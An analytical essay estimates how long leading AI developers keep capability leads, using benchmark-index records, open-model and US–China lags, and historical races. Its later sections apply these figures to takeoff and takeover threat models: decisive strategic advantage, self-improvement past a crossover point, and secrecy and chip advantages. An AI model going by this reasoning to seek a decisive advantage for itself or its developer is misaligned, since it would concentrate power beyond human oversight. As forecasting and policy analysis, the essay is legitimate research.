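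But both companies knew that OpenAI had already succeeded. OpenAI kept the details secret and hid the model's raw reasoning from users, but it announced that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning and that results improved with more training and more computing time per answer. Rivals could tell from this which approach was worth funding, much as Soviet physicists could from the Smyth Report. The 130 days are therefore a follower lag, and the tie between DeepSeek and Moonshot is weak evidence of how close two teams would be without a common hint.

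The lag also depends on which release counts. DeepSeek had put a preview of its reasoning model online on 20 November 2024, only 69 days after o1-preview. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, also lists reasoning models from Google on 21 January 2025 and Anthropic on 24 February. The timing suggests that all these developers were following OpenAI. They may also have recently acquired language models good enough for the method to work, in which case some might have found it soon without OpenAI's example. The dates are consistent with both explanations.

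Results on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad look even closer together. OpenAI announced on 19 July that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. Former medalists had graded OpenAI's answers. The Olympiad's own graders marked Google DeepMind's, and the company said it had waited for the official results.

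The two-day interval is a very poor measure of who was ahead. The human contestants sat the papers on 15 and 16 July, so no developer could have claimed a result on those problems before then. Because the Olympiad is held only once a year, two developers would have recorded their success in the same week even if one's model had been good enough in September 2024 and the other's only in early July 2025. A shared deadline distorted the gap in the satellite race in the same way.

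### How to read a lag from an index

Measuring capability lags requires a scale that can compare models from different years. A single benchmark (a standard set of test problems) works only for a while, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones solve nearly all of it. Epoch AI therefore combines more than 50 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, which gives the expected score for a model of capability *C*. Such a curve has the form

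score = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

Here *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, meaning the capability at which a model scores 50%, and *a* is how steeply scores rise around that point. If *a* is 0.2 and *D* is 140, a model with a capability of 140 will score 50%, and one with 150 will score 88%. On an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 120, the same two models will score 98% and 99.8%, which are too close to give much evidence of which model is better.

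Epoch estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together from all the available scores, so it can compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks, as long as enough other models link those benchmarks. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixed it by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Since September 2024 the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year, so one point corresponds to about 26 days.

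The capability lag is the time between the first model to reach a score and the first rival model to reach it. Two models almost never have the same score, so the measured lag depends on which earlier model the rival is compared with. DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.7, between OpenAI's o1-mini (136.6) and o1 (142.7). It was 130 days behind o1-mini and 34 days behind o1, the first model to score at least as high as R1.

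scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that one of these choices overestimates the lag and the other underestimates it. OpenAI presumably passed R1's level at some time between the two releases. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each side's scores and measure the distance between the lines. That avoids the choice, but it assumes that progress between releases was steady, which is hard to check from outside.

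### How long developers stayed in first place

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had the highest ECI score for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. Seventeen models led from then until June 2026, according to a July 2026 analysis by Epoch AI. They held first place for a median of about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days.

This is not a seven-week lead over rivals. A later edition of Epoch's table, which includes models up to early August 2026, also shows 17 changes at the top after GPT-4, but in eight of them one OpenAI model replaced another. That leaves nine completed tenures, if a developer's tenure ends only when a different developer takes first place.

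| Developer in first place | From | Until | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 29 February 2024 | 352 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 9 April 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 20 June 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 200 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 216 |
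| Google | 18 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 180 |

The median tenure in first place is 84 days. OpenAI was in first place for 86% of the period, and its five tenures were much longer than most others. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place on 9 June 2026 and still held it at the beginning of August.

A developer's time in the lead is not the same as the time a rival needs to match a particular model, because the leader keeps improving while the rival catches up. OpenAI set four successive records during its 216 days in the lead in 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed all four on the same day.

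| OpenAI model | Released | Days until OpenAI's next record | Days until Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 55 | 216 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 58 | 161 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 61 | 103 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 42 | 42 |

In November 2025, one could reasonably have said that Google had been six weeks or seven months behind OpenAI, depending on whether the important capability was the one OpenAI reached in October or the one it reached in April. For a developer that wants time to be careful with a specific dangerous capability, the relevant lag starts with the first model that has it.

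By that measure, rivals had matched 17 records in the table by early August 2026. The median lag was 96 days, and the lags ranged from 16 days to 352 days for GPT-4. Rivals matched six records within 50 days but took more than 120 days to match five others. By this measure, AI developers follow one another far faster than the manufacturers in Agarwal and Gort's study, where competitors took 3.4 years even in the most recent period.

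Leads do not seem to have shortened since GPT-4. The median lag was 56 days for the four records set between February and June 2024, and 104 days for the twelve set after that. These samples are small, and several records share the same follower, so the apparent lengthening may not be real. Models have also been improving faster. Epoch found that the best score rose by about 14 points a year after reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. At those rates, a 96-day lead equals 3.7 points with reasoning models and 1.6 points without them, so a lead of the same length now means a bigger difference in capability.

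OpenAI also matched its rivals' records faster than they matched its own. It was the first to match each of the four records that Anthropic and Google set before 2026, taking 16, 23, 40 and 84 days. Its 13 records lasted a median of 104 days before a rival matched them. The exception is Fable 5, whose score OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol missed by 1.4 points in July 2026.

### How much depends on tiny differences

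A rule that counts any higher score as a match can add months to the measured lag because of a trivial difference in score. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, 84 days after o3. In the latest table, Grok 4 has 146.91 points and o3 has 147.06, so Grok 4 does not count as a match and the lag for o3 is 216 days. The uncertainty in each score is about ten times the difference between them. Epoch's 90% interval for Grok 4 is 145.3 to 148.5, and o3's is almost identical.

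Epoch also refits the index whenever it adds models or benchmarks, which can change old scores. Grok 4 scored slightly higher than o3 in the edition Epoch used for an analysis in May 2026, but the two were equal in the July edition. With the May edition, o3's lead would have been 84 days instead of 216, although neither model had changed.

Claude Opus 4.6 similarly misses GPT-5.2 Pro's record by 0.09 points in the latest table. If both near misses counted as matches, the median lag would fall from 96 days to 84. The median is therefore much more reliable than the lag for any one model, but the data don't support an estimate more precise than "about three months".

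The date when Anthropic overtook OpenAI also depends on the index. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much for 5.7 percent more* reports that when Fable 5 came out, Anthropic had the top two models on the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis's index. Anthropic must therefore have already been ahead of OpenAI there with its previous model, Claude Opus 4.8, and have taken the lead in May 2026 or earlier. In Epoch's latest table, Opus 4.8 was well short of OpenAI's best model, and Anthropic took the lead only with Fable 5, on 9 June. In the July edition of Epoch's table, even Fable 5 was slightly behind, so Anthropic never took the lead.

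### Open models behind closed ones

Some developers publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run and modify these open models. Others keep the weights secret and sell access to their closed models. The lag between closed and open models matters because a developer can restrict who uses a closed model, but nobody can do much to restrict an open one after its release.

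Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured this lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. They took the best open model available that day and looked for the most recent date when the leading model of any kind was not significantly better. To test significance, they repeatedly drew a random sample of benchmark scores and refitted the index. They counted an open model as caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of these samples.

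The average lag was four months under a generous rule, which counts an open model as having caught up even if it loses to the older leader in 19 samples out of 20. When Edwards and Emberson instead required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag rose to six months. The six-month figure seems better for estimating when open models have really matched a capability, while the four-month figure is more useful for estimating the earliest they might have done so.

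Using a similar approach, Epoch had found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025. Open models took much longer to match GPT-4. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that no open model matched GPT-4 on WeirdML, a separate benchmark, until Meta's largest Llama 3 did so more than a year later. The lag for GPT-4 in the ECI table is similar, at 497 days. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is very uncertain, however, so under the generous rule some weaker open models may have counted as catching up much sooner, which could reconcile this long lag with the three-month average.

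All these figures may be too low, because open developers appear to tune their models to public benchmarks more aggressively than closed developers do. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's estimates, the four-month gap would become nearly eight months. But the private results may overstate the gap, because people who run private benchmarks often use outside companies to host the open models, and those companies may run them badly.

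The lag also varies with the task and the index used to measure it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, on which the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier, on Artificial Analysis's general index. The same calculation with ECI scores gives a lag about twice as long, almost seven months, because the first closed model to score as high as GLM-5.2 was Gemini 3 Pro.

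### Chinese models behind American ones

Epoch AI found that every model to hold the highest ECI score since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

The later table shows a similar lag for more recent models. From o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026, American developers set nine records that a Chinese model had matched by early August 2026. The lags ranged from 116 to 286 days, with a median of 217, or about seven months. Chinese developers had not yet matched GPT-5.4 Pro, which was then five months old. These few cases show little sign that the lag was shrinking.

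A lag measured on a single day can mislead, because it grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model. On 15 July 2026, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and an American model had first reached its score 7.1 months earlier. Moonshot released Kimi K3 the next day, and the lag fell to 4.4 months. Commentators who measure the lag just after an impressive Chinese release will tend to conclude that China has nearly caught up. Epoch's averages avoid this problem.

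Some widely reported comparisons measure differences in scores rather than time. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports a 2.7% difference between the best American and Chinese models, citing Stanford University's annual AI Index. A rival could take three weeks or a year to close a small difference in scores, depending on how quickly scores are rising and how hard the remaining problems are. The 2.7% difference is therefore compatible with a seven-month lag.

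### Release dates and what developers had before them

All these lags are measured between release dates, which a developer can choose. OpenAI released o3 just 16 days after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it had announced o3 on 20 December 2024, more than three months before Google's release. If the announced version was as capable as the released one, OpenAI was ahead of Google throughout, and the three tenures from September 2024 to November 2025 become a single tenure of 432 days. Very short lags between releases probably more often mean that the rival already had a finished or nearly finished model than that it caught up quickly.

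Some models also reach selected customers long before the public. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its partners were already using the model to find and fix software vulnerabilities. Epoch's July table lists an early version of that model but gives it no ECI score, so Anthropic may have overtaken OpenAI some weeks before the release of Fable 5 in June without the index showing it.

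The newest models inside a company are harder still to date. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's later model Mythos 5.2, discusses a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was for an internal model one generation newer than the one Anthropic was releasing. METR had also tested an early version of the model being released, and it was better at AI research than the public version.

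Release dates would give the right lag if every developer held its models back for the same length of time. But a developer that is well ahead can wait, while one that is behind has reasons to release whatever it has, so the leader's true lead would be longer than the public one. The error can go the other way when a company announces results early. In October 2026 Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which immediately ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index, but Mowshowitz complains in *AI #192* that nobody outside Google could use it yet. Dating Google by that announcement and its rivals by their releases would make Google look further ahead than it was.

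### Why most of these lags are not independent gaps

AI developers learn from one another much as other companies do, and nobody has measured how much time this saves them. For example, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, so the two companies that most often traded first place in 2024 shared a good deal of early experience.

*Distillation* is a kind of copying that older industries did not have. A developer sends many questions to a rival's model and trains its own on the answers. It gets some of the rival's capability without learning how the rival produced it. This works even when the rival keeps its methods and weights secret, as long as it sells access to the model. Developers guard against distillation. The Decoder reports that Anthropic gave Fable 5 extra safeguards for requests related to it, as well as for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

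It is often hard to establish whether distillation happened. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later wrote that the model underlying R1 was trained on web data, that some of the pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that R1 could have learned from those answers indirectly. If DeepSeek is right, a developer can borrow from a rival unintentionally because the rival's customers post its model's answers online. This is the same difficulty as in Merton's case of the statistics textbook, on a much larger scale.

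Rivals therefore took a median of 96 days with this kind of help. A developer that kept a model entirely internal would cut off distillation and hide that the capability was possible, though it could not stop its employees from leaving. Its rivals would probably take longer than 96 days, but these data can't show how much longer, because the table includes only models that their developers chose to make public.

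## What historical gaps can say about future AI leads

AI developers have recently matched one another's best models after a median of about three months. Whether a lead of that length matters depends on how fast AI is improving at the time. *Takeoff* means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let its holder take over the world, whether or not it tries. Most forecasts from past gaps compare the length of a typical lead with the length of the takeoff.

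### Bostrom on lags and the speed of takeoff

Bostrom studied past technology races to judge whether several AI projects would go through the takeoff at the same time. He concluded that the nearest rival was typically between a few months and a few years behind. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish it before the second starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. If it lasts months or a few years, either could happen.

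Even if takeoffs overlap, one project could still dominate, because a takeoff that speeds up widens the gap in capability between projects. In Bostrom's example, a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to the *crossover*, after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and only three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would reach superintelligence three months before its rival reached the crossover.

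Bostrom also thought there was a limit to how short lags could get. If two projects try different approaches and one works better, the other may need many months to switch, even if it can watch everything its rival does. Reasoning models don't fit this very well. DeepSeek put a preview of its own online 69 days after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so either it switched quickly or it was already trying something similar.

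His own historical examples raise a problem for the forecast. China kept the secret of silk for more than 2,000 years, while the Soviet Union matched the American atomic bomb in four. If lags shrank as the world sped up, twentieth-century lags may overstate those in a period when everything moves much faster.

### Why Hanson and Christiano expect small leads

The economist Robin Hanson thinks AI could greatly speed up economic growth, but he doubts that one project could get far ahead of everyone else. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?*, he argues that such a lead would require unusually *lumpy* progress, meaning a few big advances instead of many small ones. Research on innovation generally finds that most of the value comes from small improvements. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he also says that progress isn't lumpy in any academic field when measured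 by citations. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, he writes that a sudden takeoff by one small system seems unlikely for the same reason.

Hanson thinks of intelligence as a large collection of separate skills. A system that beat people at most tasks would need thousands of good components, and he doesn't see how one project could improve them all faster than the rest of the world combined. A project could keep its improvements to itself, but it would give up sales that could pay for more research.

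In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a better one and often nearly as useful, as Scott Alexander recounts in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano therefore expects slightly weaker AI to transform the economy, and rivals to have it, before anyone builds extremely powerful AI.

Katja Grace (2014) makes a related argument in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book. She points out that most of a project's improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, so the rest of the world should be improving about as fast as the project.

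In Grace's discussion, Christiano described one exception. If AI research suddenly became far more valuable than other resources, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. He thought this was fairly unlikely, especially if people saw the change coming. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive advantage, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

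The record since 2023 supports the prediction of small leads better than it supports smooth progress. Epoch's index rose more than twice as fast after reasoning models appeared, so these models look like a fairly large jump in progress. But several rivals had reasoning models within six months. A large advance may therefore give its discoverer only a short lead if others can see that it works. It is still unclear how long the lead would last if the discoverer hid the advance.

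### Kokotajlo's argument and its correction

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, accepted much of Christiano's view but drew a different conclusion. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he assumed that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed, and still gave at least a 30% chance that one project would gain the ability to take over the world.

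His evidence came from military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, because ironclad steamships could defeat any number of older vessels. He argued that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910. This comparison is generous to Germany, because its army depended on fuel and supplies that nobody could have provided in 1910.

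If a 30-year lead was enough then, the equivalent lead at ten to a hundred times the speed would be about four months to three years. Kokotajlo thought leads of that length were fairly common in technology. Historically, countries lost their leads because ideas leaked out of whole economies over decades. An AI project would have fewer people to watch and would need to keep its secrets for only a few years.

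The investor Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a similar comparison in the "The Free World Must Prevail" section of *Situational Awareness*, using the 1991 Gulf War to show how decisive a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can be. He expects AI to compress decades of military progress into a much shorter period. The Gulf War shows how much a lead of decades can matter, but it doesn't show whether anyone could get one.

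Kokotajlo later withdrew the main argument of his post. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. When everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

He compares two rivals that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars accelerating onto a highway. If one car enters the ramp three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most ideas are public, it is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance grows slightly, while the lead in seconds shrinks a lot.

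Suppose the leader gains 100 ideas a year, 90 of them public and 10 its own, while the rival gains the same 90 and 8 of its own. If the leader starts 100 ideas ahead, the rival is about a year behind.

If everything then speeds up tenfold, after a year the leader has gained 1,000 ideas and the rival 980, so the leader is 120 ideas ahead. But at its new speed, the rival can gain 120 ideas in about six weeks. To still be a year ahead, the leader would have had to gain ideas almost twice as fast as its rival.

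A leader that does much more of the work itself could regain its lead. If 30 of its 100 ideas were its own, and the rival had the 70 public ones plus seven more, the lead would still drop to less than two months when everything sped up tenfold. But it would then grow, reaching about five months by the end of the first year and about a year by the end of the third. In the *Review*, Kokotajlo also suggests that a company with about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. It therefore matters a lot how much of the progress happens inside the leading company and stays there.

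### From months to capability

Let *L* be the lag and *D* the time in which capability doubles, both in months. If the follower travels the same path *L* months later, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*).

A developer with a four-month lead is ahead by a factor of 2 in capability if capability doubles every four months, and by a factor of 16 if it doubles every month. The table also includes lags of three months, about the recent median between leading developers, and seven months, about the recent median between American and Chinese developers.

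| Lag | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 8 |
| 4 months | 1.3 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 months | 1.5 | 3.4 | 128 |

The last column rests on the assumption that today's lags would stay the same in a much faster takeoff, which is the mistake Kokotajlo corrected. If the leader's advantage stayed at a factor of 2 while the doubling time fell from four months to one, the lag would also fall to one month. Someone who predicts a factor of 16 therefore has to explain both why capability would double every month and why rivals would still be four months behind.

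METR's doublings are in the length of software task a model can complete with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A developer whose model can handle tasks twice as long doesn't necessarily have twice the income or military power. At the recent rate of progress, a four-month lead is a little under five points on Epoch's index. On a benchmark with the slope used in the previous section's example, that would raise a score from 50% to about 72%. This is a real advantage but seems unlikely to be decisive.

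There is some evidence that *D* has already shortened. METR found that the length of these tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and roughly every three to four months for models since 2024. But Epoch's index has risen at a fairly steady rate since reasoning models appeared, so the evidence is better for a single acceleration than for a continuing one.

AI progress could accelerate further if AI does more of the research itself. Bostrom gives a simple model in which capability doubles every 18 months until the crossover. The next doubling takes 7.5 months and the one after that less than five. A project four months ahead of an otherwise identical one is only 17% more capable when it reaches the crossover, but more than five times as capable 17 months later. Bostrom meant the model only as an illustration. In it, capability becomes infinite 18 months after the crossover,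 which is impossible for a real project.

Other forecasts imply smaller effects. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. If the share rose evenly, a developer three months behind would be about seven percentage points behind. Davidson expected significantly superhuman AI within a year after AI could do all jobs, and the same lag could matter more then.

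*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. If a century's progress took five years, a three-month lead would be worth five years of ordinary progress, and a seven-month lead almost twelve. At that pace, a developer would need an 18-month lead to meet Kokotajlo's standard of 30 years. No record in Epoch's table lasted that long, and the longest, GPT-4's, lasted 352 days.

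The strongest reason to doubt a large acceleration is that AI research needs computing power as well as ideas. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander considers a fast takeoff in which China is six months ahead of the United States one evening and has fusion power and starships by the next morning. He doubts this could happen when computing power is often the limiting resource. Automated researchers may think of experiments much faster than people, but they would still have to wait for chips to run them.

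A lead could also last for economic reasons without any such acceleration. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two competing economies that differ in AI technology, deployment and hardware. The leader can learn from using its AI widely and spend the profits on more hardware, and these advantages can strengthen each other. Depending on the assumptions, early leads either fade as technology spreads or grow until the follower can no longer compete.

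Sytsma ran thousands of simulations across wide ranges of assumptions. A modest lead became permanent in some and not in others, so the results show that this could happen but not how likely it is. The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human labor and that people can deploy it reliably, both of which would make AI more valuable to a leader.

### How the number of rivals changes the expected lead

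The expected gap between the first and second teams depends on how many teams are trying. Suppose their finishing times are independent and follow the same normal distribution with standard deviation *s*. The expected gap is 1.13*s* for two teams, 0.67*s* for five and 0.54*s* for ten. If *s* is six months, these gaps are 6.8, 4.0 and 3.2 months.

Going from two teams to five shortens the gap much more than going from five to ten, so losing rivals could matter a great deal when there are few. If the average gap among five evenly matched developers were three months, and costs or mergers reduced them to two, the expected gap would rise to about five months.

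These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that finish dates follow a normal distribution. Teams might instead be searching for one idea, with a constant chance of finding it each month. Or most might finish near the same date, with a small chance that any one team finds a shortcut and finishes much sooner. The next table compares the expected gaps, assuming that the chance of a shortcut falls by the same proportion for each extra month it saves.

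| Teams | Normal distribution | Constant chance each month | Occasional shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13*s* | 1.00*s* | 1.00*s* |
| 5 | 0.67*s* | 0.25*s* | 1.00*s* |
| 10 | 0.54*s* | 0.11*s* | 1.00*s* |

If teams occasionally find shortcuts, adding more teams doesn't shorten the expected gap between the first and second to finish. It becomes more likely that one team finishes very early, but the second is still just as far behind on average. Anyone who expects competition to keep leads short is therefore assuming that large shortcuts are rare.

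This makes Hanson's argument about lumps somewhat more precise. Suppose a project takes four years on average and consists of 100 equal steps, each with a constant chance of completion at any moment. Good and bad luck mostly cancel out across the steps, so *s* is about five months, and the expected gap between the first two of five teams is about three months. If the project were a single step with the same average time, the expected gap would be a year.

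But the calculation treats each step's luck as independent. A team with better researchers or more chips will be faster at most steps, so its advantages add up instead of canceling. On a four-year project, being 10% faster throughout means finishing about five months earlier. Progress in small steps therefore shortens leads that come from luck but does little to shorten a better team's lead.

Shared inputs also break the assumption of independence. If all the teams are waiting for the same generation of chips, or read the same paper, they will tend to be early or late together. This shared variation doesn't widen the gaps between them, so if it accounts for three-quarters of the variance in finishing times, the expected gaps are half as long as the formula gives. That may be one reason AI developers have stayed so close together.

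Unequal computing power, by contrast, widens the gap. If one of two teams can expect to finish two standard deviations before the other, the expected gap rises from 1.13*s* to 2.10*s*, almost all of which is the head start. Adding teams with too few chips to compete makes little difference. A field of ten developers, eight of them far behind, will have about the same lead as a field of two.

### Whether past discoveries are a fair comparison

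Because of truncation, historical gaps understate how long a slow rival would need. AI developers usually keep going after a rival beats them because a second good model can still earn money, so their slow finishes are recorded. The gaps between them could therefore be much longer than most recorded gaps in science if they were cut off from each other's work.

Copying has the opposite effect, because it lets AI developers follow one another sooner than they could alone. But a close follower must have started some of its work before the leader's release. Mansfield found that imitators needed about 70% as long as innovators. If a leading model took a year to develop, a rival that started on the release date and saved the same proportion of time would be about eight months behind. A rival only three months behind would have had to start at least five months before the release, unless copying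 saves much more time in AI than in the cases Mansfield studied. This suggests that hiding a release would lengthen the lead, but perhaps not severalfold.

The best historical comparison may be public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Bostrom cites it as a mathematical invention that needed no new physical infrastructure and that its first discoverers kept secret. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found what is now called the RSA method in 1973. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found it independently at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1977.

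The British and American discoveries were a little over three years apart. GCHQ revealed its work only in 1997, so news of it could not have stopped or helped the American team. Few people outside government were working on the problem before the mid-1970s, which would tend to make the gap longer than one between well-funded AI companies. This is also a single case, and it became famous because the second discovery was so important.

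Industrial races give another reason to expect trailing companies to catch up. *Is AI like disk drives?* cites research by Reinganum and by Lerner suggesting that firms behind the leader may innovate more. In disk drives, the firm with the highest storage density could take a large share of the market. A leader already has profitable products that its next one would partly replace, so it may gain less from an improvement than a challenger would.

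This pattern is not obvious among AI developers. OpenAI often broke its own records on Epoch's index, and it matched rivals' records faster than they matched its own. Still, the leader's incentives could change if it believed its rivals were far behind.

The historical evidence makes a lead of a few months plausible for a developer that releases its work. A lead of a year or more wouldn't be surprising if the developer kept its work secret, though this is based on very few good cases. A lead of decades would require rivals who weren't seriously trying or who lacked an input they couldn't buy.

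### Secrecy, chips and pauses

Secrecy protects only the ideas that a developer produces itself. If 90% of its progress comes from public research, hiding the other 10% will not keep most of its methods from rivals. Hidden ideas also tend to leak eventually. Mansfield found that details of new products generally reached rivals within about a year. But if AI progress became much faster and leaks still took a year, the leaked details would be many doublings out of date when rivals got them. Secrecy could therefore be a weak defense now and a much stronger one during a takeoff.

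According to Lawfare, "AI 2040", a plan by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, would remove this advantage by agreement. It proposes that the United States and China be extremely open with each other about AI research, which would give each side less reason to fear a hidden lead. But openness also makes copying easier, so a leader would agree only if it valued a slower race more than the lead it gave up.

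Chips are harder to copy than ideas. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a rival with the same methods but half the computing power would be about eight months behind, and one with a quarter about 16 months. A shortage of chips therefore delays rivals but doesn't stop them permanently.

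If better methods arrived faster, the lag would shrink even though the rival still had half as many chips. A halving time of four months would reduce the eight-month lag to four. But if AI systems do most of the research, the company with more chips also has more researchers. It might then find better methods first and keep them to itself, in which case the lag would not shrink this way.

The same reasoning applies to US export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. If chips were the only difference, the seven-month lag of Chinese models would mean their developers had about 55% as much computing power as the leader. They probably have less than that, so copying or more efficient methods may be making up some of the difference. Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad, buy smuggled ones or use Chinese-made ones, and the controls give Chinese chipmakers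 more customers.

But even perfectly effective export controls would do little to increase one American company's lead over the next. The nearest rival to an American leader has usually been another American company, which can buy the same chips. The controls mainly affect the United States' lead over China. That lead matters more if the government would stop or merge the leader's American competitors in a crisis.

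A developer that pauses while its rivals keep working shortens its lead by the length of the pause. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks, and in September it said it would pause training of its most capable models while it added safeguards. Two weeks is about 15% of a 96-day lead. If capability doubles every four months, a two-week delay leaves a developer's models about 8% less capable than they would have been. If it doubles every month, the shortfall is about 27%. A pause therefore sets a developer back more when progress is faster, which is also when it is likely to want more time for precautions.

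A pause may set a company back less in practice. A company that pauses one kind of training can continue other research, and its rivals may have to stop for similar reasons. If they all paused for the same length of time, no company would lose any of its lead. A company that is ahead can also pause without falling behind, as long as it knows roughly how far ahead it is. That is hard to know when its rivals may not have released their best models, and a company that overestimates its lead could lose it before noticing.
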